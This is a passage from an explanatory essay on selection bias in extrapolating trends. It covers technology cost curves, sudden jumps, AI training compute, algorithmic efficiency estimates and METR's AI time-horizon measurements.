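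The argument relies on a version of the self-sampling assumption in which each moment of a person's experience is a random draw from all such moments, past, present and future. According to the essay itself, this may be false. Even if it is true, it does not clearly support the conclusion.

Suppose 110 billion people will ever live if AI ends humanity soon, and 11 trillion if humanity survives. A randomly chosen person is certain to be among the first 110 billion if humanity ends soon, but has only a 1% chance of being among them if it survives. Since we are among them, the random-draw principle favours early extinction by 100 to 1. This is the doomsday argument again, and it supports the opposite conclusion from the essay's. To avoid it, the essay needs further assumptions, such as that later civilisations will remember or simulate people like us in enormous numbers.

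A setback would also have to be very long to add many observers before advanced AI arrived. The essay's guess is that a conventional war between the two countries would delay AI by perhaps five years. At about 130 million births a year, that adds 650 million people, or 0.6% of everyone who has ever lived. One commenter on the essay, who takes the shadow seriously, thought the delay would have to last about 1,000 years. That would add about 130 billion people and roughly double the total.

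The shadow also concerns past disasters that would have prevented us from being here, which a disaster in 2035 can't do. People alive today exist whether or not AI later kills everyone, so their existence can't be evidence that something will prevent that. A forecaster who wants to allow for a war should estimate its probability in the ordinary way. When the essay appeared in May 2025, the Metaculus forecast for a war between the United States and China before 2035 was 13%.

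## How have technology trends fared, counting those that ended?

People outlive the technologies they work on, so researchers can pick many trends in advance and count how many break. The largest tests come close to this, but they use cost records collected afterwards.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compares six rules for predicting cost, using yearly cost and production figures for 62 products, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy technologies and beer. Each series covers between 10 and 39 years. In the general form of Moore's law it tests, cost falls by the same percentage every year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aeroplanes in 1936, cost falls by the same percentage every time total production to date doubles. This relationship is also called an experience curve. The other rules use each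 year's production or combine several of these variables.

The researchers tested the rules by hindcasting, which meant fitting each rule to the data up to a past year, forecasting the cost in a later year and comparing the forecast with the real cost. They did this for every possible pair of years, which gave 37,745 errors. One rule, from the economist William Nordhaus, fitted past data well but forecast so erratically that they left it out of the final comparison. The other five did about equally well, with Wright's law slightly ahead. For all five, the square root of the error (measured in powers of ten) started at about 0.17 and grew by about 0.025 a year. A typical forecast was therefore off by about 9% after one year, by a factor of 1.5 after ten years and by a factor of 2.8 after twenty.

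Wright's law and Moore's law gave similar forecasts because production of nearly every product grew exponentially. If total production doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is the same as a fall of about 11% a year. The forecasts differ only if the growth of production changes. If it slows, costs keep falling at the same rate under Moore's law but fall more slowly under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues say that their database has too few such cases to tell the laws apart, and that annual production in it rarely drops much. Plenty of products lose their market, which suggests that the database is missing many of them.

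### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used much of the same data and a simpler rule. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, like the share prices in the floor model. To forecast, they took the average yearly change over the last m years and extended it from the latest cost. If the shocks have a typical size of K, the variance of the error τ years ahead is

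K²(τ + τ²/m).

The first term comes from the τ future shocks. The second comes from error in estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m yearly changes, which has a variance of K²/m, and extending it for τ years multiplies this variance by τ².

For a product whose shocks are typically 7% a year, a forecast based on five yearly changes will typically be off by 8% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and a factor of 2 after twenty. With 30 yearly changes, the twenty-year error falls to a factor of 1.5.

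Farmer and Lafond checked the formula against 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, each looking at most 20 years ahead and using only five yearly changes. Errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size, because good and bad years tended to come in runs. They therefore added a correlation between neighbouring years and chose its strength to match the errors, so the overall size of the errors was not an independent test of the model. The match at all 20 horizons with a single setting is better evidence for the model.

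They then applied the model to solar modules, which had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. The price was $0.82 per watt in 2013, and the median forecast for 2030 works out at about $0.15, with a 95% range from roughly $0.02 to just over $1. Under the model, there was a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

The evidence is thin for long horizons, however. The number of hindcasts from a series grows roughly with the square of its length, so products with long records dominate. American milk, with 79 years of data, accounts for about a fifth of the 6,391 hindcasts. At a horizon of 20 years, only nine of the 53 series are long enough to provide any, and 54 of the 121 hindcasts are for milk. Giving each technology equal weight made little difference to the results, but it doesn't increase the number of technologies at long horizons.

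At horizons of more than 11 years, progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast. We would expect this if some trends fade, but the evidence is weak because so few technologies remain at those horizons.

### What never got into the database

Both studies used whatever data was available. To enter the 2013 database, a product needed at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, and the unit being priced had to stay the same. If 5% of new products disappeared from the market each year, 40% would be gone before they had ten years of data. If 10% disappeared each year, 65% would be gone. The database would look much the same in either case. This matters most for forecasts of new products. It matters less for a product that already has a ten-year record, but if the manufacturer gives up on that product, its series stops and the end of the trend never counts as a forecasting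 error.

Some products that lasted also have no series. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, reused 51 of the series and warned that they came from published experience curves, not from a representative sample of products. People mostly publish an experience curve when they have a falling cost to show. Of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, 39 are in the chemical category, and many of those series come from a 1972 Boston Consulting Group book, so they end before the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, which raised the cost of making chemicals from oil.

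Farmer and Lafond also removed some failures themselves. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and American corn. They wanted to study technologies that improve, but they judged improvement from the whole of each series, including years the hindcasts were meant to predict. A product whose cost fell for ten years and then climbed back over the next ten would fail this test, so the sample would lose a clear example of a broken trend.

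The effect on the size of the errors is harder to judge. Refined cane sugar was one of the 13, yet Nagy and colleagues found it among the easiest products to forecast because its price hardly moved. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of their technologies, and found that errors still grew in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a few unusual products, but it can't show the effect of technologies that are missing because they failed.

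Poor measurement has the opposite effect and makes the errors larger. Some series record prices instead of costs, and the data treat television sets as the same product even though they improved greatly. Both teams expect cleaner data to reduce the errors. The published errors for an established product could therefore be too large or too small, but the chance that a new technology's costs stop falling is almost certainly higher than it appears from the database.

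Later work suggests that the case for Wright's law is weaker than its narrow win implied. Lafond and colleagues gave its forecasts the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have, and it still beat Moore's law only slightly. They also note that causation can run the other way, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. Costs that fall for reasons unrelated to production experience could therefore still produce an experience curve.

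Researchers still use the rule to make forecasts. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of space launches with data to 2025, uses Wright's law to project that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 to $1,600 by the end of the decade and to $300 by 2040. Its central scenario has the mass launched growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. It uses the average from that year because a statistical test found that costs began to fall faster with experience around then. It also tries growth rates from the past ten and thirty years. Even so, launch costs became an interesting subject once they had started to fall quickly.

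### Famous trends that ended, and famous trends that didn't

People who argue about extrapolation usually rely on well-known cases.

| Trend | What many people expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Official airspeed record | Ever faster aircraft | No new record since 1976 |
| Processor clock speed | Continued doubling | Stalled at 3 to 4 gigahertz around 2005 |
| Cost of American nuclear electricity | Cheaper power | Rose by a factor of two or three |
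| Solar installation | Growth would level off | Kept growing |
| Birth rates in countries where they were falling | The fall would level off | Kept falling for years |

The airspeed record rose through several generations of engine, from propellers to jets. After a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, broke the record in 1956, its average rise increased from about 26 to about 208 km/h a year. If that pace had continued after 1976, the record would now be around 14,000 km/h, but it is still about 3,500 km/h. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that the record stalled because the last type of engine reached its limit and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one.

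Clock speed, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, roughly doubled every two years in the 1990s. Heat then limited further increases. In the twenty years since 2005, the top speed of desktop processors has less than doubled, to about 6 gigahertz. Transistor counts kept rising, so the same chips are an example of both a trend that stopped and one that continued.

Nuclear power is a different case, because its cost never really fell. Farmer and Lafond report that for several decades, forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three. Extending the actual trend would have been more accurate than the experts' forecasts. The cost of building coal plants is a clearer example of a trend that ended. It fell for much of the twentieth century, then began to rise around 1980.

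The solar and birth-rate examples come from Alexander's mock "hall of fame" of premature predictions that a trend would end. Each edition of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, forecast that solar installation would level off, and each time it kept growing. The United Nations also wrongly expected falling birth rates to level off. Alexander notes that the fall may have ended in South Korea in 2025, but rates were still falling in Colombia and Chile.

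Solar forecasts have also been too high. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated solar energy's growth and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario in which solar panels would supply 16% of electricity in 2050. As of late 2026, solar supplies far less than 20% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond gave no error estimate for their figure and warned that production departs from an exponential trend more readily than cost does.

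None of these examples gives a base rate, because people chose each of them after seeing how it turned out. Alexander picked forecasters who had called the end of a trend too early, while someone who doubts AI forecasts will pick aircraft and clock speeds. If forecasters had called the end of 100 trends and been right about 80, Alexander could still list the 20 they got wrong. Similarly, a sceptic could write an essay about five trends that broke even if the other 95 out of 100 had continued.

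The solar chart also makes one mistake look like many, because it has a separate line for each edition of the outlook and every line is wrong about the same trend, for much the same reason. These failed forecasts are therefore much weaker evidence about trends in general than the same number of failed forecasts of different trends would be.

### Counting sudden jumps

The best-known attempt to count breaks in technology trends also began with a selected list. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps forward. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate, minus the years the jump took. If a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it would have made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

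Of the 38 trends AI Impacts examined, 12 (32%) had at least one jump that stood out clearly from the earlier trend and equaled more than a century of progress at the previous rate. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in the energy released per kilogram of explosive. Computer chess ratings from 1984 to 2018 had no jump of ten years or more. But AI Impacts (2019) drew its cases from about ninety suggestions of changes that might have been sudden, many of them from Facebook, Quora and personal contacts, so it treats 32% as a loose upper limit for trends in general.

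The online essay *a prior for technological discontinuities* tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. After reading about each one, its author judged that 12 of the 50 (24%) had made a big jump. The author guessed that a third of those would pass the stricter test used by AI Impacts, which gives 8%. The technologies that jumped took an average of 88 years to do so, counting from 1750 or the technology's start, whichever was later. That is about a 1% chance a year.

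These judgements were probably generous. Someone who had worked on the AI Impacts study commented that it had covered eight of the same 50 technologies. The essay's author thought that seven of these had plausibly made a big jump, but the study had found jumps in only three. The Wikipedia list also includes only technologies important enough to get into a history, so inventions that came to nothing are missing from it.

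Both counts cover jumps forward, which make an extrapolated date too late, but leave out trends that stalled, which make it too early. A study of this kind can easily miss a stall. AI Impacts' airspeed record series, for example, runs from 1903 to 1976 and contains one jump, the Fairey Delta 2. It stops in 1976 because the last record was set then, and a list of records gains no entries during a stall, so the fifty years without progress are not in the data.

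### Track records are selected too

We could also ask how well people have forecast technologies, but only some forecasts can be scored. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a panel of experts rated research questions about AI forecasting, and one of the highest priorities was how to check forecasts that have only partly come due.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that most past attempts to forecast AI have not been very effective. Their main exception is a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. This was a good forecast of a well-measured quantity, but people remember it because it came true, and there is no matching list of textbook graphs that turned out to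 be wrong.

Carie Mullins's retrospective study of old technology forecasts is more systematic, but it too covers only forecasts that were precise enough to score. Suppose we find 100 old forecasts, can score 40 of them, and discover that 20 were right. The success rate among the scored forecasts is 50%, but the rate for all 100 could be anywhere between 20% and 80%. We can't assume that the vague forecasts were as accurate as the precise ones, since people tend to make precise forecasts about things that are already measured, and those have often been changing steadily.

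The timing of the check can distort the record even when every question is precise. Lehmann showed this for Metaculus questions that resolved before their deadlines, and also gives an example from earthquakes. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published the chances of large earthquakes in different parts of California over the next 30 years. In 2019, earthquakes of up to magnitude 7.1 struck near Ridgecrest, where the survey had put the chance of one above 6.7 at less than 10%. Anyone who scores only the earthquakes that have happened so far will think the survey's figures were too low. But the forecasts run until 2038, so the earthquakes it expected elsewhere may still come.

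The direction of this bias depends on the question. With AI milestones, it makes progress look too fast. But if people in 2026 score forecasts about whether certain trends will break by 2040, they can settle only those about trends that have already broken, so trends will look more fragile than forecasters expected. Lehmann's preferred solution is for forecasters to give a probability for each year instead of a single figure for the whole period. Anyone could then check the forecasts for past years without waiting for the deadline.

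## Is the growth of AI computing power a selected trend?

Products that fail early rarely reach the databases that people use to forecast costs. The main record of AI training compute has a similar selection effect, because it includes only models that somebody has noticed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, keeps this record, and many forecasters extrapolate from it.

### How researchers draw the line

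Epoch AI's database includes only models that have reliable documentation, learn from data and have actually been trained. Epoch AI marks a model as notable if it has more than 5,000 citations or a million monthly users, was the best of its time at a recognised task, was important to the history of the field, or cost enough to train. The cost threshold is $1 million in 2023 dollars or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is higher.

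The cost rule selects models by a measure very close to the quantity on the graph. A model that is neither good nor famous counts only if it was expensive. Hardly any early models cost $1 million, so the rule should raise the recent end of the line more than the early end and make growth look a little faster.

Developers often don't publish a model's training compute, so researchers estimate it. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), better known as "AI and Compute", used two methods. The first multiplies the number of operations needed to process one training example by the number of examples and the number of passes through them. The second multiplies the number of chips by the training time and by the chips' assumed speed, about a third of their top speed. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often credited with starting the deep learning boom, the first method gives 4.7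 × 10¹⁷ operations and the second 5 × 10¹⁷.

Other estimates are rougher, and OpenAI aimed only to be within a factor of two or three. But a threefold error at one end of a ten-year record would shift an estimate of fourfold yearly growth only to about 3.6-fold or 4.5-fold.

Missing models are a bigger problem. Epoch AI's dataset has a compute figure for only 1,429 of its 3,731 models. The 2022 version counted only the final training run, so it left out runs that developers abandoned. Epoch AI has searched for large models whose makers reveal little by looking for unfamiliar ones that score as well as models known to have used more than 10²⁵ operations. This search would miss a huge run that produced a poor model. Such gaps may not distort the measured growth of compute much, but they make spending on compute look more reliably successful than it was.

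The growth rate also depends on whether the trend line is fitted to every notable model or only the largest. Suppose the number of notable models trained each year rises from ten to 100 over 14 years, and a model's compute typically differs from that year's average by a factor of ten. The largest model would use about 35 times as much compute as a typical model in the first year and about 320 times as much in the last. If the compute of typical models grows 4.1-fold a year, that of the largest will grow about 4.8-fold, because there are more models to choose from. Both would grow at the same rate if the number of models and the spread between them stayed the same.

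A single extreme model can also distort a trend fitted to the largest models. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, advise against fitting a trend to record-setters for this reason. The main outliers are AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used most of their compute to generate practice games. In a May 2024 analysis of models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they came out, Epoch AI found that compute had grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018 without these two programs and 3.3-fold with them. An early outlier makes growth look faster in the years before it and slower in the years after it.

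### Why a doubling time of 3.4 months became six

OpenAI found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a 300,000-fold increase. It fit this trend to results that were well known, had used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had used little compute, which it left out of the fit. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Training the transformer took about 15 times as much compute as training AlexNet, which works out to a doubling only about every 14 months.

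The 3.4-month trend stopped almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found that the computing power used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, while the trend implied about ten doublings. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero to December 2023 gives a model trained with about 7 × 10²⁹ operations. Epoch AI estimates that Google's Gemini Ultra, among the largest models of that month, used 5 × 10²⁵, so the forecast would have been more than 10,000 times too high.

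Sevilla and colleagues gathered 123 systems and found that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. When they kept only the 31 models released from September 2012 to December 2017, close to OpenAI's period, the doubling time was 3.7 months. Adding the next four years raised it to 5.7 months. This suggests that OpenAI found faster growth mainly because its analysis came out just after the largest jump in the series, rather than because its list of models was very unusual. A mutual fund company creates a similar bias when it opens a fund to the public after its best years, though OpenAI need not have intended the effect.

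Sevilla and colleagues prefer another explanation, that a separate trend of very large models began in late 2015 and OpenAI mixed it with the trend for other models. They picked out the large models by eye, then chose a statistical cut-off that reproduced their choice. Other cut-offs gave similar results, but the idea of two trends still came from looking at the graph.

The table shows how the doubling time changes with the models and the period.

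| Models included | Period | Doubling time in months |
|---|---|---|
| Selected large runs (OpenAI) | 2012–2018 | 3.4 |
| Milestone models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2012–2017 | 3.7 |
| Milestone models (Sevilla and colleagues) | 2010–2022 | 5.6 |
| Notable models (Epoch AI) | 2010–2024 | 5.9 |
| Ten largest at release (Epoch AI) | 2010–2024 | 5.0 |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo programs (Epoch AI) | 2018–2024 | 5.8 |
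| Ten largest, with them (Epoch AI) | 2018–2024 | 7.0 |
| Notable language models (Epoch AI) | 2017–2024 | 3.7 |
| Leading language models (Epoch AI) | Since 2020 | 5.2 |

A thousandfold increase takes 2.8 years at the fastest of these rates and 5.8 years at the slowest. The choice of selection rule can therefore move a forecast by about three years, which matters much more for a prediction of 2029 than for one of mid-century.

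Language models grew so quickly after 2017 because they started small and were catching up with the rest of the field. They caught up around 2020, with OpenAI's GPT-3, and have since grown about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives the same figure for the leading language models since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. Starting in 2020 is more cautious than starting in 2017 because it leaves out the years of catching up.

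A fairer test uses only what people could have known in advance. Up to June 2020, the compute of notable models had grown 3.2-fold a year and that of the ten largest 6.9-fold. Extending GPT-3's compute at those two rates gives about 2 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁶ operations for December 2023. The extrapolation worked, since Gemini Ultra's 5 × 10²⁵ falls within that range, but the range spans a factor of 15 and GPT-3 was itself a record-setter.

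The record is becoming harder to check. In 2026 Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. At fivefold annual growth, the largest model of July 2026 should have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷. If no such model appears in the record, readers can't tell whether nobody trained one or a developer trained one without disclosing it.

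### Has the trend in chips broken?

Chip sales don't depend on which models a researcher finds notable. Epoch AI estimates them by splitting Nvidia's reported revenue between types of chip, using the company's comments to investors, and dividing by estimated prices. It uses similar evidence for other chipmakers.

In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI adds that growth may have slowed further since 2024, but this further slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

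In January 2026 Epoch AI had estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year, using data since 2022. The two estimates are compatible, since one year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year. Someone who extrapolated the 3.3-fold rate would have averaged a surge with the slower growth that followed it.

The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Nvidia's H100 chip. A longer series suggests that year was exceptional. Epoch AI found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. When growth is steady, total stock and quarterly sales grow at the same rate. The sixfold rate lasted only about a year, but the longer trend seems to have held.

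Training compute differs from total AI computing power because it depends on the share of the world's chips used to train one model. It has grown about twice as fast each year as chip sales, which is possible only while developers put a rising share of the chips into one run or train for longer. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Once a few companies hold most of the chips, their computing power can't keep growing faster than total production allows.

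Epoch AI's figures for chip sales in the third quarter of 2025 add up to the equivalent of about 3.9 million H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their top speed, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations, 24 times as many as Grok 4's training used. If training compute keeps doubling every year relative to chip sales, a single run will need a whole quarter's chips after about four and a half years, in early 2030. Using older chips as well would delay that point, but companies also need chips for research and for serving customers.

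After that, growth in training compute would have to slow to about 2.5-fold a year unless chip production sped up. The slowdown would matter little for a threshold that developers reach before 2030. But getting from Grok 4 to the evolution-based estimate of 10⁴¹ operations would take about 20 years at fivefold annual growth and 36 years at 2.5-fold.

### Selection in estimates of algorithmic progress

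Forecasters often multiply the growth of training compute by the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much less compute or data a model needs each year to reach the same performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates the growth of efficiency from published models. It fits each model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting text, to its size, training data and publication date. Any improvement over time that size and data don't explain counts as algorithmic progress.

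Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this treats every lab in a given year as having equally good algorithms. If we look only at data, and ignore errors that no amount of data can remove, the loss L of a model trained on D units of data in year Y is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − γ(Y − Y₀) − βε.

Here B is a constant, Y₀ is a reference year, β is the benefit of more data, γ is the yearly improvement at a fixed amount of data, and ε is how much better the lab's algorithms are than usual for that year. Algorithmic progress is γ/β, the yearly growth in data that would have given the same improvement. Ho and colleagues could not observe ε, so their regression leaves it out.

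This does no harm if ε is unrelated to D. But labs choose how much data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are on smaller experiments. Let s be the percentage by which a lab's algorithms are better for each 1% more data it uses than is usual for the year. If r is the true rate of progress and g is the growth rate of data, both in logarithms, Whitfill's result simplifies to

measured progress = (r − sg)/(1 + s).

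For example, suppose data grows 2.7-fold a year (g = 1) and algorithms actually improve by 65% a year (r = 0.5). If labs with 10% more data have algorithms that are 2.5% better, s is 0.25 and the regression estimate is only 22% a year. If their algorithms are 2.5% worse, s is −0.25 and the estimate is 172% a year.

The estimate is too low when labs with more data have better algorithms, and too high when they have worse ones. This holds if data has been growing, more data helps, algorithms are improving and s is above −1. If s were below −1, the estimated effect of more data would be to make models worse.

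Nobody knows the sign of s. Firms with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers, which would make s positive. But Whitfill also imagines two labs competing to release the best model, where one has much better algorithms. That lab can win with a modest amount of data and has no reason to pay for more, which would make s negative.

The effect could be large. In simulations that used the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 16.5% when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and at 93% when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns that these figures depend on the simulations' assumption about how much labs differ.

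Experiments that hold algorithms fixed give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Whitfill suggests, as a first pass, that Ho and colleagues therefore overstated progress about ninefold. But selection can't explain the whole gap. To turn 0.37 into 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89, and selection that strong would also inflate γ. Given the measured rate of about 0.9, true progress would then be 0.1 − 0.89g, which is negative if data grew by more than about 12% a year. Training datasets grew far faster than that, and few people think algorithms got worse. Ho and colleagues attribute the gap to the scale of the models in their data.

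A ninefold error in the rate of algorithmic progress would change a forecast by much less than ninefold. A natural-log rate of 0.9 multiplies efficiency by about 2.5 a year, and a rate of 0.1 multiplies it by about 1.1. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer who needs 1,000 times more effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would wait 2.8 years at the higher rate and 4 years at the lower one. Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding something that changes a lab's compute without affecting its algorithms.

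### Approaches that left no curve

In the 1980s much of the money in AI went to expert systems, programs that applied hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's judgement. Companies also sold Lisp machines, computers designed for the programming language that many AI researchers used. Both markets collapsed around the end of the decade. Neither can appear in a graph of training compute, because an expert system does no training and Epoch AI includes only models that learn.

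OpenAI extended its analysis back to 1959 and noted that AI's booms and busts hardly show in the compute used by learning systems. This is weak evidence that the busts did little damage. If funding dried up and researchers trained fewer notable systems, the graph would have fewer points, but they could still lie on the same line. Sevilla and colleagues fitted their 1952 to 2010 trend to just 19 models. Epoch AI also says its coverage before 2010 is sparse, especially outside deep learning, and comes mostly from textbooks and reviews, which tend to mention early work that led to something.

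If expert systems had succeeded, people might now be extrapolating the number of rules in the largest systems and paying little attention to neural networks. Whichever approach won, people would probably have a growth trend to extrapolate. Deep learning's success is therefore weaker evidence that AI approaches in general keep improving once they take off.

It does less to weaken a forecast about deep learning itself. As with Stambaugh's paired assets, a failed approach is evidence about the survivor's prospects only if the same cause could make both fail. One common explanation for the decline of expert systems is that rules were expensive to write and maintain, which does not apply to models that learn from data. But investors could lose patience with either approach.

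The known breaks in the growth trend of training compute include both accelerations and slowdowns. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 21 months, in line with Moore's Law. Extending that trend to 2022 would have predicted about a 100-fold increase, but training compute grew by a factor of tens of millions. A record of what worked can leave out approaches that failed, and it can also lead a forecaster to miss an approach that is about to take off.

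### Causes that can be checked without the history

Sarma and colleagues write that compute trends ["follow from hardware economics"]().

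## Is the growth of AI capability a selected trend?

Researchers can check estimates of training compute against the number of chips sold, but AI capability has no natural unit. To measure its trend, they have to choose which tasks to set, how to mark them, which models to test and which results to plot. These choices can make AI look more capable than it is at a given moment (an error in the trend's level) or make it seem to improve faster than it does (an error in the slope). A constant error in the level shifts a forecast date by the same amount however distant the capability threshold is, while an error in the slope shifts it more the farther away the threshold is.

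### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of AI capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes the 228 tasks that METR adopted in January 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks the result. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, usually about four attempts per task, and takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR could not get valid timings and used an expert's estimate instead.

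METR then runs each AI model about six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success, p, from the human time, t:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, α reflects how capable the model is, and β is how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Suppose t is in minutes and the fit gives α = 7 and β = 1. The model then has an 88% chance of success on a 32-minute task and a 12% chance on a 512-minute task. Its 50% time horizon is 128 minutes, where the odds are even, and its 80% horizon is 49 minutes.

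A model's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks it can do, not how long it works on them. A 50% horizon does not mean that the model has an even chance of solving every task of that length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

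Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line through the models that set a record when they came out. The slope gives the doubling time. The original study appeared in March 2025, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis on the larger set of tasks. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the analysis again with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the doubling time from that update as 3.6 months.

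| When METR reported it | Models included | Doubling time in months | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Since 2019 | 7 | 3.3-fold |
| March 2025, tentatively | 2024 onwards | 4 | 8-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.5 | 3.6-fold |
| January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 | 6.9-fold |
| November 2026 | Recent leading models | 3.6 | 10-fold |

As with training compute, the estimated growth rate depends heavily on the starting year. The estimate for the whole period has barely changed since the first study, while the estimates for recent years all indicate faster growth.

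### Plotting only the record-holders

METR's trend line leaves out every model that failed to set a record. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) uses a list of 28 models, 15 of which had held the record. Choosing the model with the best measurement favours models that were measured too high, so the line sits above the typical leading model.

As with the largest training runs, this selection biases the slope only if it gets stronger over time. Suppose that the leading models in any year are equally good, that their true horizons double every seven months, and that each measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. If METR tests three such models in the first year, the best result will be about 1.4 times too high on average. If it tests ten in the sixth year, the best will be about 1.9 times too high. The measured doubling time would then be 6.7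 months instead of seven. The true effect is probably smaller, because a mistake in timing a task affects every model that attempts it and so doesn't favor one model over another.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this by preparing the METR horizons and three other measures of capability in four ways. The first version kept only models that set records, and the second kept every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record. The third recorded the best available model on each day, and the fourth drew straight lines between records so that a burst of releases would not look like a burst of progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four versions. Plotting only frontier models therefore raises the level a little but does not explain the speed of growth.

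### The people who failed the tasks

The human times also contain a survivorship bias, because METR averages only successful attempts. If two people finish a task in two hours and two others give up after eight, METR counts it as a two-hour task. This makes tasks look shorter than they are for the people METR recruited, so METR underestimates AI horizons.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimated the size of the effect. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all too long or all too short by the usual difference between two people, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number shifts the trend line without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a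 2.3-fold error shifts a forecast by a little over four months.

ErnestScribbler could not test for one error that would change the slope of the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would seem to take less time than an average professional would need. METR would then underestimate the horizons of the newest models, which are the ones that can do such tasks, and so underestimate growth. The opposite error is also possible, since experts may overestimate how long a task takes when nobody has timed it.

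### Tasks a computer can mark

METR chooses tasks that a program can score, so it can run about a thousand attempts per model. Automatic scoring also makes a task useful for reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model tries many solutions and learns from those that score well. Developers have used this method heavily since 2024, so models have improved most on the tasks that are easiest to test.

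METR's trend clearly overstates the level of AI capability on ordinary work. METR writes that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check. It expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

The evidence about the slope is mixed. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other kinds of task, including self-driving and computer use, and found similar exponential trends at different levels. But the method works only where longer tasks are harder for AI, and Nguyen and Fithian note that this relationship was weak for questions about videos. It was also weak in a later study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A domain where human time is a poor guide to difficulty can't produce a clean horizon trend, so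 the domains with clean trends are themselves a selected group.

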